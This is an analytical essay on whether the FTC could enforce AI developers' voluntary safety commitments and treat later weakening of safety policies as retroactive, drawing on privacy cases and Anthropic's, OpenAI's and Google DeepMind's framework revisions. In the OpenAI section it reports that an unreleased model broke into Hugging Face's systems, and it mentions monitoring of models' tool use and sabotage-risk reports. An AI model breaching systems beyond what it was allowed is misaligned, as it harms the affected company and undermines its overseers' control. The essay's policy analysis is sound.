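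A low score does not show that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. The FTC could find out more than the researchers did, because it can demand internal documents.

The study also provides evidence on whether the promises are definite enough to enforce. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or about 76%, and the team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. A company accused of breaking one of these commitments could therefore easily argue that the wording was too ambiguous to enforce. That defence would be much weaker for the most definite promises in developers' own safety policies.

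### The September 2026 accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 raises the same question about newer promises. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

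Besides the external auditors and board committees, the companies agreed to adopt controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also agreed to give the staff who oversee models enough power to stop those models from hacking into other systems. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to.

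The accord is one page long and states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). On Kelley Drye's reasoning, this would not matter, because the consequences would come from Section 5. Much as in July 2023, company leaders made public commitments at the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the accord "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He was probably not referring to consumer law, but the deception test depends on what a reasonable person would take a company to have promised.

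It is less clear that the government sees the accord this way. Duball observed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with AI misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the FTC's investigation a day after the signing but did not connect it to promises in the accord.

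### From breaking a promise to rewriting it

Kelley Drye's argument covers only broken promises. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test every new model before release. If it then releases an untested model, the FTC could allege deception. But if it first withdraws the promise and announces this clearly, nothing on its website is false when it releases the model, so the FTC would need an unfairness charge like the one in Gateway.

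Nobody appears to have published an argument for this further step, so this is a reconstruction. A business chooses the one of two developers with the stricter safety policy, builds its product on that developer's model and pays for a year. The developer then weakens the policy. The business cannot cheaply rebuild its product on another model, much as Gateway's customers could not take back their addresses. It would therefore be unfair for the developer to apply the weaker policy to this customer without consent, even if it announced the change. The principle extends beyond personal data, because the FTC's earlier case against Orkin was about a promise to keep pest-control fees fixed.

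The best reason to extend the rule to AI safety policies is that a duty to keep promises would otherwise have little effect. A developer about to break a commitment could amend its policy the day before, so the FTC would have a case only against developers that failed to amend their policies first.

### Safety policies as revisable plans

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) makes the most detailed case for freedom to revise, defending Anthropic's decision that year to make its safety policy less rigid. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, then later joined Anthropic and led the work on the new version, so he was defending his own project, although he wrote in a personal capacity. He discusses how people should judge revisions and does not address consumer law, so any legal conclusion drawn from his argument is also a reconstruction.

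Karnofsky regarded Anthropic's original policy as a first version that the company would improve with experience. He thought it could serve its main purposes without being ironclad. It would give the company a reason to prepare safeguards in time, because missing its own published standard would be embarrassing. It would also let developers test practices that governments might later require, and help people agree on which risks were serious.

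Karnofsky's first reason for wanting flexibility is that the evidence about risk has turned out differently than he expected. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to expect a single, recognisable line between safe and dangerous models. A promise that takes effect at such a line may need rewriting if developers spend a long time unsure which side their models are on.

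Karnofsky, who led the revision, also argues that a rigid promise can become harmful. People generally understood the old policy to imply that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable future models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that it would develop such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do this while its competitors carried on. If Anthropic had needed its customers' consent to drop the commitment, it might have had to follow a course he considered a mistake.

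Smaller commitments can also misdirect effort. Anthropic's old policy led the company to focus on protecting model weights, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected more ordinary security work as a result. He adds that when employees find a requirement unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

Some of his evidence is more favourable to firm commitments. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it required many teams with other priorities to work towards one goal. Anthropic could amend the policy throughout, which supports his claim that a revisable commitment can still work. But many people thought the policy was firmer than it was, so it is hard to know whether an openly provisional one would have achieved as much.

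Karnofsky acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own under some conditions, and he says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. This admission could make his argument harder to use as a legal defence. If the FTC judges a promise by the overall impression it makes, as Kelley Drye says, a developer may have promised more than its policy strictly required.

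The White House commitments provide a less controversial example of early wording that needed revision. In the July 2023 version, some commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. Wang and colleagues point out that the September version instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. This was sensible because some of the new signatories might otherwise have had no model covered by those commitments. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which is the revised text, also recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. A rule that treated every change as suspect would make such corrections harder, although the privacy rule applies only to material changes that weaken a promise.

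### Whether liability would deter commitments

Developers might promise less in the first place if the FTC could punish them for weakening their safety policies. The rule would most burden those that had made the strongest promises. A developer that had promised to halt development at a certain threshold would risk a lawsuit by weakening that promise, but a promise of only "further review" would leave little to weaken.

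Karnofsky gives some support for this prediction. He writes that many people see it as dishonourable for a company to loosen its policy, and that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had shared that view. A developer that expected a legal penalty for loosening its policy would have a similar reason to start with a modest one, though Karnofsky was not writing about legal penalties. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published after Democrats won control of Congress, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that their commitments matched what they were telling Congress and regulators.

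This evidence, one person's hindsight and a law firm's advice to clients, is fairly thin. Neither source shows that a developer withdrew or weakened a promise because it feared the FTC. Nine more companies signed the White House commitments after Kelley Drye publicly warned that the FTC could enforce them. Sixteen companies made new promises in Seoul in 2024, and six signed the 2026 accord. The risk of liability for broken promises has not ended voluntary commitments, though it may be one reason so many are vague.

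Liability for rewriting a promise could do more to deter developers from making one, because they could no longer escape a bad commitment by announcing a change. The privacy cases are of limited help in predicting this. Companies kept publishing privacy policies after Gateway, but California has required most commercial websites that collect personal information to post one since 2004. California now also requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy, so they could not respond to the rule by having no policy, but they could make their policies less demanding. The deterrence argument is therefore most persuasive for commitments that go well beyond what the law requires, and a limit on weakening commitments would also be most useful there.

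### A duty to publish and explain changes

Some lawmakers and scholars would use disclosure to hold developers accountable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety policy must publish the new version with a justification, but it does not need its customers' consent. New York has also passed a transparency law for developers.

The research behind this approach is better evidence for disclosure in general than for a specific duty to justify changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommends a "trust but verify" approach in which companies publish information about their systems and outsiders check it. It also supports whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It does not endorse any particular bill,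 and none of its eight main principles deals with amendments to safety policies.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their scores. They recommended that companies make voluntary commitments that are precise, suited to their business, and publicly verifiable. For example, six months after making a commitment, a company might publish a report on what it had done. Their paper is not fully independent support for the California report, because Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both.

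Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the independent auditors in the 2026 accord but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International. His proposal is about who sees the audits, but it reflects the same view that a company should not be the only judge of its own conduct.

Early thinking about safety policies also included a duty to explain. Karnofsky quotes a 2023 post by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which proposed an escape clause for developers whose competitors were rushing ahead. A developer that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was continuing even though this was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers some of that language too strong, but he still wants people to judge each revision on its merits, which they can hardly do unless the developer explains it.

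The case against relying on consumer consent is strong, though mostly implicit in these proposals. Consent works for privacy because the person who agrees is the person whose data is at stake. With a safety policy, a customer may agree to a change that endangers other people. Karnofsky mentions that Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse sometimes block harmless requests, and that some customers ask for exemptions. These customers might gladly consent to a weaker policy, but the people whom a biological weapon would harm would not be asked.

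Regulators, researchers and rival developers can also examine an explanation, and most of them can judge better than a subscriber whether a change is dangerous. Requiring an explanation still allows Karnofsky's kind of revision, because a developer that learns a commitment was misguided can say so and drop it.

The obvious weakness of relying on a published justification is that a developer can explain a bad change and make it anyway. In the Facebook case, the FTC did not consider advance notice enough. Someone who thinks safety promises should be at least as secure as promises about the privacy of a user's friend list will not be satisfied with an explanation.

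### Where the views part

**Retroactivity.** In Gateway, the FTC could separate old data from new by date. Supporters of extending the rule must identify something comparable that customers handed over or bought under the old safety policy. Supporters of free revision can answer that a developer makes a new decision with each model release, so a new policy applies only to the future. Retroactivity matters much less to supporters of disclosure, since a developer can explain a change whether or not it affects existing customers.

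**The reserved right to amend.** Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision, and Karnofsky thinks people should have expected it. The best reply available to those who consider safety policies binding is that the FTC gave little weight to a similar clause in 1Health. Under a duty to explain, a company could still amend its policy but would have to explain the change.

**Reliance.** The argument for extending the rule depends on customers choosing a developer partly for its safety policy, because the FTC would have to show that the promise was material to them. Karnofsky describes a policy meant to influence the company's staff, governments and other developers, and hardly mentions customers as an audience. A legislature, by contrast, can require disclosure for the public's benefit even if no customer reads the policy.

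A subscriber's injury is hard to identify when a developer weakens a safeguard against biological weapons. Karnofsky would also dispute that a less rigid policy makes anyone less safe. The FTC has to prove injury if it relies on unfairness under Section 5. A disclosure law avoids this problem because a legislature can require an explanation without proof of injury.

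## What would count as a retroactive change to a safety policy

A safety policy mostly contains promises about how a developer will treat its own models, which the developer owns throughout. Extending the privacy rule to safety policies requires finding an equivalent of the addresses that Gateway already held when it changed its terms.

The addresses mattered because parents had given them to Gateway in return for a promise and could not take them back, while Gateway continued to decide how to use them. A company also owns things that predate a policy change, such as servers and unfinished products, but customers have no claim on how it uses those. A change to a safety policy could therefore reasonably be called retroactive if someone outside the company had already given something up under the old policy and the new policy changes what they get in return. This test is inferred from the privacy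 cases, and the FTC has never stated it.

### An invented case: 40,000 contracts

Suppose a developer publicly promises in March that every model above a certain danger threshold will run behind a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, for as long as the developer sells that model. In May, 40,000 businesses sign twelve-month contracts for a model above the threshold and start building products on it. In September, the developer openly deletes the promise, with about eight months left on the contracts.

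The developer could apply the deletion only to models it has not yet trained. That would not change what the 40,000 businesses bought. A model trained next year comes after the policy change, like the address of a parent who orders a reading course in August 2003, after Gateway has posted its revised policy. A business considering the new model can read the current policy and go elsewhere. The same applies to the businesses that signed in May, because the Gateway order protected information customers had already supplied but gave them no right to the old terms for information they supplied later.

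If the May contracts were for whichever of the developer's models was newest, the date of purchase matters more than the date of training. A customer might have paid in May for a year of access, and the developer might move them to a replacement model in November. That customer paid for the replacement before the policy changed, even though the developer had not yet built it.

Suppose the developer also has a finished model that it has not released. This looks more like stored data, because the model existed in September and the developer trained it while the promise was in effect. But nobody outside the company has paid for it or built anything on it. The promise covered models that the developer sells, so it did not yet apply to this one. The closest parallel in Gateway would be an order form that the company had designed but no parent had filled in. The answer would change if some customers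 had paid in advance for early access.

The model that the developer has already sold is the closest match to the addresses Gateway had already collected. The businesses committed to a year of payments and built their products while the developer's promise about that specific model was in force. If the developer switches off the filter in September, it changes something they are already paying for. The FTC's 1980s case against Orkin is arguably an even closer precedent than Gateway, since Orkin's customers had bought a continuing service and the company changed a term it had promised to keep fixed.

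| The developer applies the deletion to | What the businesses had given up by September | Nearest counterpart in Gateway | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models it has not yet trained | Nothing, unless their contracts cover future models | Addresses collected after the revised policy | Prospective |
| A finished model it has not released | Nothing, unless they paid for early access | A form nobody had filled in | Prospective |
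| The model it sold in May | A year's payments and the work of building on the model | Addresses collected before the revised policy | Retroactive |

The sold model still differs from the addresses because the harm is easier to undo. Gateway could not restore a parent's privacy once a telemarketer had her number. The developer could undo much of the harm of changing the terms late by refunding the remaining eight months and giving the business enough time to move to another model. A business that had written its software around the model would still have to pay for the move.

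Consent would also work differently. Gateway could take one parent off the list it rented out and leave the others on. The developer could likewise keep a filter on for each customer who refuses the change. But many of the safeguards in safety policies protect a model as a whole. If the developer had promised to guard the model's weights against thieves, it could not guard them for only some customers. If even one of the 40,000 customers refused, the developer would have to keep the safeguard for everyone until that customer's contract ended. The rule would therefore restrict developers much more than it restricted Gateway.

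The developer could sell the same model to new customers under the new policy. A business that signs in October, after the developer has dropped the promise, has no more claim to it than the parent who ordered in August. It is harder to say when protection for the May customers should end. The promise applied for as long as the developer sold the model, but the May customers had paid for only a year. Their protection should probably end at renewal, because each business can then read the new policy and decide whether to keep using the model.

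A developer might face a charge for changing its policy even before it switches the filter off. In 1Health, the FTC brought a charge over new terms that the company had not yet used. On that theory, deleting the promise for the sold model in September would be enough for a charge, even if the filter kept running unchanged until the last contract expired. That theory would be the most contestable part of any case, as it would have been in 1Health if the company had fought.

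### When an updated model becomes a new one

Developers often update a model while keeping its name, which makes it harder to sort policy changes by model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to developers' safety policies. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety policy called for new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

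When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

That inference may be wrong, and Google had not changed its policy. But the episode shows that a lot can depend on a label the developer chooses. A developer could call a model old when it wants to rely on earlier tests, and new when it wants to apply a weaker policy. In the invented case, the contract would be a better guide than the label. The customer signed in May, so whatever the developer supplies under that contract counts as bought in May, even if an October update has made it a very different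 model.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy is a good test of this sorting because the company published both the old and new versions in full. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 was the highest that Anthropic had defined in detail.

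Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
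| Dangerous models in general | No training or deployment until safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A promise to delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead | Mainly future |
| Models that could help a novice build certain weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft | "Maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections | Existing and future |
| Models for which Anthropic cannot put ASL-3 safeguards in place | Interim measures, and if those fail, withdrawing the model or deleting its weights | No counterpart | Existing and future |
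| Training a model at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security | A pause until that security is in place | No counterpart | Future |
| Models that could greatly speed up AI research | At minimum, protection against theft by states | Ambitious security research, fuller internal records and reports with outside review | Future |

The largest change, in the first row, was mostly prospective. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, confirms that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Dropping that commitment mattered most for models that would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic did not believe it had any such models.

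Anthropic's own reasons support this reading. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments had been slow to act. Like Karnofsky, it said that the thresholds were ambiguous and that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

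In version 3.0 itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". These are the company's own reasons for its decision, but the dates support its claim that it was acting in advance.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy updates page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. A model would reach that threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed it would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level.

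Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold. Anthropic now promises to report on the risk of sabotage by its models and expects to be able to argue that the risk is low, but does not guarantee that it can. If Anthropic had later decided that Opus 4.6 was more capable than it first thought, customers already using the model would have had a weaker promise than before. But Anthropic had published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk before the change, so the practical difference may have been small.

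Other parts of the revision clearly applied to models that people were already using. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards to some of its models since May 2025. In version 3.0, Anthropic lists the main protections, including filters at least as robust as its original ones, and promises that "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold that requires these protections, but promised to keep the protections themselves. A customer who had signed an annual contract in January 2026 would have struggled to show that this part of the policy had become materially weaker.

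Dropping the rule on withdrawing models is a better candidate for a retroactive change. Version 2.2 set conditions for storing a model as well as for releasing it, so Anthropic's obligations continued after the launch. If Anthropic found that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and could provide neither those safeguards nor an adequate temporary substitute, it promised to "de-deploy the model" and offer a less capable one, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to do this. But the promise covered models customers were already using in February 2026, and version 3.0 has nothing equivalent.

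Few customers would want Anthropic to restore this promise, because a business that had built its product on Claude would have lost the model if Anthropic had ever carried it out. The 40,000 businesses in the invented case might value their filter, or at least be indifferent to it, but Anthropic's customers had a commercial reason to welcome the promise's removal from the policy. This change is therefore the closest to Gateway's in timing but the least like it in its effect on customers who had already paid.

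Version 3.0 also changed the terms for future customers. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one of its new Risk Reports, it promises either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If a business signs up under these terms, Anthropic could later alter a safeguard on a model already in use without breaking its promise, as long as it reported noteworthy changes and made that effort to limit the risk.

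### Anthropic's smaller revisions

Some of Anthropic's other changes are easier to classify. On 14 May 2025, in the revision that Rost criticised, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights and that theft was not the main route to the dangers in question.

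At that point, all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2, the lower standard. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model later that month. The timing suggests that it had finished, or nearly finished, training that model when it relaxed ASL-3, which makes the model a real counterpart to the finished but unreleased one in the invented case. Critics could fairly object that Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it. But no customer had yet bought a model under the stricter version, so the change was prospective for customers.

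Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 loosened one requirement. Anthropic now has to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all its regular-clearance staff.

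That change did apply to existing models, because each report covers every model sold to the public. Fewer employees can now compare the full analysis of those models with the public version, but probably few customers would choose a different developer because of that. The privacy rule applies only to material changes, and a change to an existing model's safeguards or oversight would also need to be material.

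### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 replaced a version from December 2023. OpenAI reduced the risk levels from four to two, High and Critical. It would not release a model rated High until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous capability. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported this as a decision about mass manipulation. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them, and clearer guidance for its staff.

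Most of the framework covers what OpenAI does before it releases a model. OpenAI tests the model, adds safeguards if it needs them, and then decides whether to release it. Once a model has properly completed this process, OpenAI has largely kept its promise, and a later change to the test affects only the next model. The developer in the invented case promised much more, since it had to keep its filter on for as long as it sold the model. A customer looking for a retroactive change therefore needs to find a promise that continues after release, and such promises are less common than promises about what a developer will do before release.

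The April 2025 revision was therefore mostly prospective. OpenAI did not release a model it rated High in cybersecurity until February 2026, ten months later. The removal of persuasion from the framework is less clear-cut. It affected future models most, since OpenAI would no longer have to test them for this ability. But it could also have affected models already on sale, if OpenAI would otherwise have retested them as people found new ways to use them.

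*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the revision, accepts that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. It argues that OpenAI should still have kept tracking the danger, because such a framework is meant to find risks long before they become problems. This is a good argument about safety, but it also shows why the change is hard to call retroactive, since what was lost was mainly early warning about models that did not exist yet.

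The wording makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI weakened other protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, found the new one better organised and much better on the dangers of misaligned models inside the company. But it found that OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A customer cannot easily show that a developer has lowered a standard if neither version stated how high it was. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

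In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company had decided to rewrite it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to an unreleased model's break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

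On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, given suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI made the decision under its existing framework and does not appear to have published a successor by early December 2026.

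Astra was then in the same position as the finished model in the invented case. If OpenAI had weakened the requirements for Critical models that summer, it would have changed the rules for a model that it had already built but nobody had bought. The measures it announced in August were stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring had covered all of Astra's tool use since 7 August and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing OpenAI needed. OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks.

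OpenAI has since released Astra to the public, so the timing of the rewrite now matters more. A new framework that relaxed a continuing safeguard on Astra would affect people who already pay for the model, whereas the same framework published in August would have affected no paying customers.

### Weakening a promise without rewriting it

A developer can also weaken a promise by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's safety report acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.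 Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI either broke a promise, as the critics say, or never made it, as OpenAI says, and in both cases no one has to decide whether a change was retroactive. But a rule that covered only formal amendments would be easy to avoid, because a developer could reinterpret its promise instead of amending it. Suppose that the developer in the invented case keeps its promise on the website and announces in September that the filter was only ever for models that can operate laboratory equipment. The 40,000 businesses would lose as much as if the developer had deleted the promise.

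A developer could even avoid safeguards without changing the policy's wording, by deciding that the model is below the danger threshold after all. Karnofsky describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how Anthropic's staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a very costly slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a rule that locked in safeguards for every sold model above a threshold would probably add to this pressure, since the developer could avoid them only by rating the model lower.

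The rule would also reward developers for revising their policies early, because if a developer drops a promise before selling any model the promise covers, no customer has bought a model under it. Karnofsky gave a different reason to revise early. Waiting until the last possible moment might have let Anthropic find a way to meet its old requirements, but he thought a late change would send a worse signal to other companies than a principled revision. Early revision would give buyers clearer terms, but it might also lead developers to abandon difficult commitments before they have seriously tried to meet them.

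### Whether the public has already acted on the promise

This analysis considers only the customer's position. A critic could reply that a safety promise protects the public continuously. While it runs, the filter in the invented case protects everyone a biological weapon might reach. Many people may also have acted on the promise without signing a contract. An engineer may have joined the company because of it, or a legislator may have settled for a weaker law. On this view, any weakening is retroactive, even if it covers only future models.

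Some evidence suggests that people outside Anthropic acted on its policy. The company says the first version encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months and helped shape early AI laws. Gallagher writes that legislators in California and New York built their laws around developers' own frameworks because they needed to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed.

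But legislators can follow a company's example without relying on it never to change. Gallagher's account suggests that the legislators were responding to political limits, and she does not claim that they passed weaker laws because they trusted Anthropic's promise to pause. She quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who warned in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

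The larger problem with the reply is that it would erase the distinction between retroactive and prospective changes, which it relies on. Gateway's original promise may also have influenced people who had not yet given the company any data, such as a parent who recommended its website to a friend. The FTC still let Gateway use new data under its revised policy. If influencing someone's plans were enough to make a change retroactive, a company could hardly ever make a prospective change, and the FTC would have had no reason to put a date in the order.

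A narrower version of the reply is more convincing. Once a model is in use, a business can decline to renew its contract, but a person the model puts at risk has no contract to end. Some consequences are also irreversible. If a developer relaxes its security and someone steals the weights, restoring the old policy will not recover them, just as Gateway could not take back an address once a telemarketer had it. Here the public is in much the same position as Gateway's customers, except that it never gave the developer anything.

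This version would still apply only to models that already exist and could already do harm. It would cover Anthropic's promise to withdraw a model that it could not make safe, a promise that customers had little reason to defend. It would not cover most of what Gallagher objects to in the 2026 revision, which is the loss of a commitment to pause before building more dangerous models. Anthropic dropped that commitment before it believed it had a model that would trigger the pause, so a limit on retroactive changes would not have prevented the change.

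## Whether reserving the right to amend protects the developer

If the FTC accused a developer of retroactively weakening its safety policy, the developer could answer that it had told everyone the policy might change. Most developers could say this, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the features these policies share.

### The amendment clauses

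Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic writes in the opening paragraph that it has "always intended for our RSP to be a living document". OpenAI also called its Preparedness Framework a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind writes in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that "We may change our approach over time" and that it expects the document "to evolve substantially".

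The companies differ more in the procedures they promise to follow. For OpenAI, the table covers the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

| Document | Who handles a change | When the company will publish it | Promise to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose it; the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the day it takes effect | No, only to record what changed |
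| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The legal department oversees it; a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish company see material changes | Within 30 days after a material change | Yes, for material changes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review it | No deadline | No |

None of the three developers promises to warn customers before a change takes effect. Anthropic comes closest, but it could publish a new version and apply it the same day. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, reports that Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 without a press release, though every earlier version had one. The review also calls the new section on governance "thin".

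Karnofsky makes a stronger version of the defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. A customer who read that warning knew the commitments were conditional.

It is debatable whether the warning covered the 2026 revision. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause alone while less careful companies carried on. It could reply that the condition was already met because some rivals had never made comparable commitments. Otherwise, it must rely on its general right to revise, which is a weaker defence.

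### How the defence fares against the privacy cases

Gateway had also told its customers that its policy might change. But it had promised them notice and a chance to opt out, and the FTC alleged that it never gave proper notice. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a company that follows its own amendment clause.

The FTC's case against 1Health is more of a problem for developers. Under 1Health's terms, anyone who kept using its services accepted the new terms. The company had arguably followed that clause, but the FTC still alleged that its retroactive change was unfair. If the FTC is right, a company cannot gain the right to make a retroactive change just by reserving it in advance. But no court has reviewed this theory, and a judge might give more weight to an amendment clause than the FTC did, especially in a contract between two businesses with lawyers.

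A clause reserving the right to amend is more useful against a charge of deception than one of unfairness. In a deception case, the clause is part of what the company told people, so it affects what a reasonable customer would have understood. The FTC's 1983 policy statement warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, but these developers' clauses are prominent. Anthropic's is in the first paragraph of its policy, and Google DeepMind's is in the overview.

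But many customers never open the policy. A business may learn of a safeguard from a launch announcement or sales presentation that does not mention amendments. Karnofsky acknowledges that even some people who followed Anthropic's policy thought it was firmer than it was.

Unfairness depends partly on whether customers could reasonably have avoided the injury. A warning helps them only if they can act on it. A cautious business might sign up for a month at a time instead of a year, and a large one might negotiate a term that keeps the safeguard in place for the length of its contract. But neither could easily escape the risk by choosing another developer, since the leading ones all reserve the right to amend.

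After the FTC's guidance of February 2024, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies in *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) to tell new and existing customers about privacy changes and not to apply them retroactively. It made no exception for companies that had reserved the right to amend. This advice was stricter than the cases require. The firm wrote that Gateway could never again apply a change retroactively, but the order allows this with opt-in consent.

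### What a better clause would look like

An amendment clause protects a company best if it is prominent and states the conditions for a change, and if the company follows it. A borrower with an adjustable-rate mortgage cannot reasonably complain when her rate rises with the index named in the contract. She would have a much better complaint if the bank had advertised a fixed rate, then raised it because a notice elsewhere said that it reviews its prices from time to time.

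The developer with 40,000 customers could similarly have promised to keep its biological weapons filter running "until a competitor sells an equally capable model without one", and put those words wherever it advertised the filter. If a competitor then sold such a model, the developer could switch the filter off without changing its promise. Its customers would have received what they bought, a filter with a stated end point. They could still dispute whether the competitor's model was as capable, so outsiders would need to be able to check the condition.

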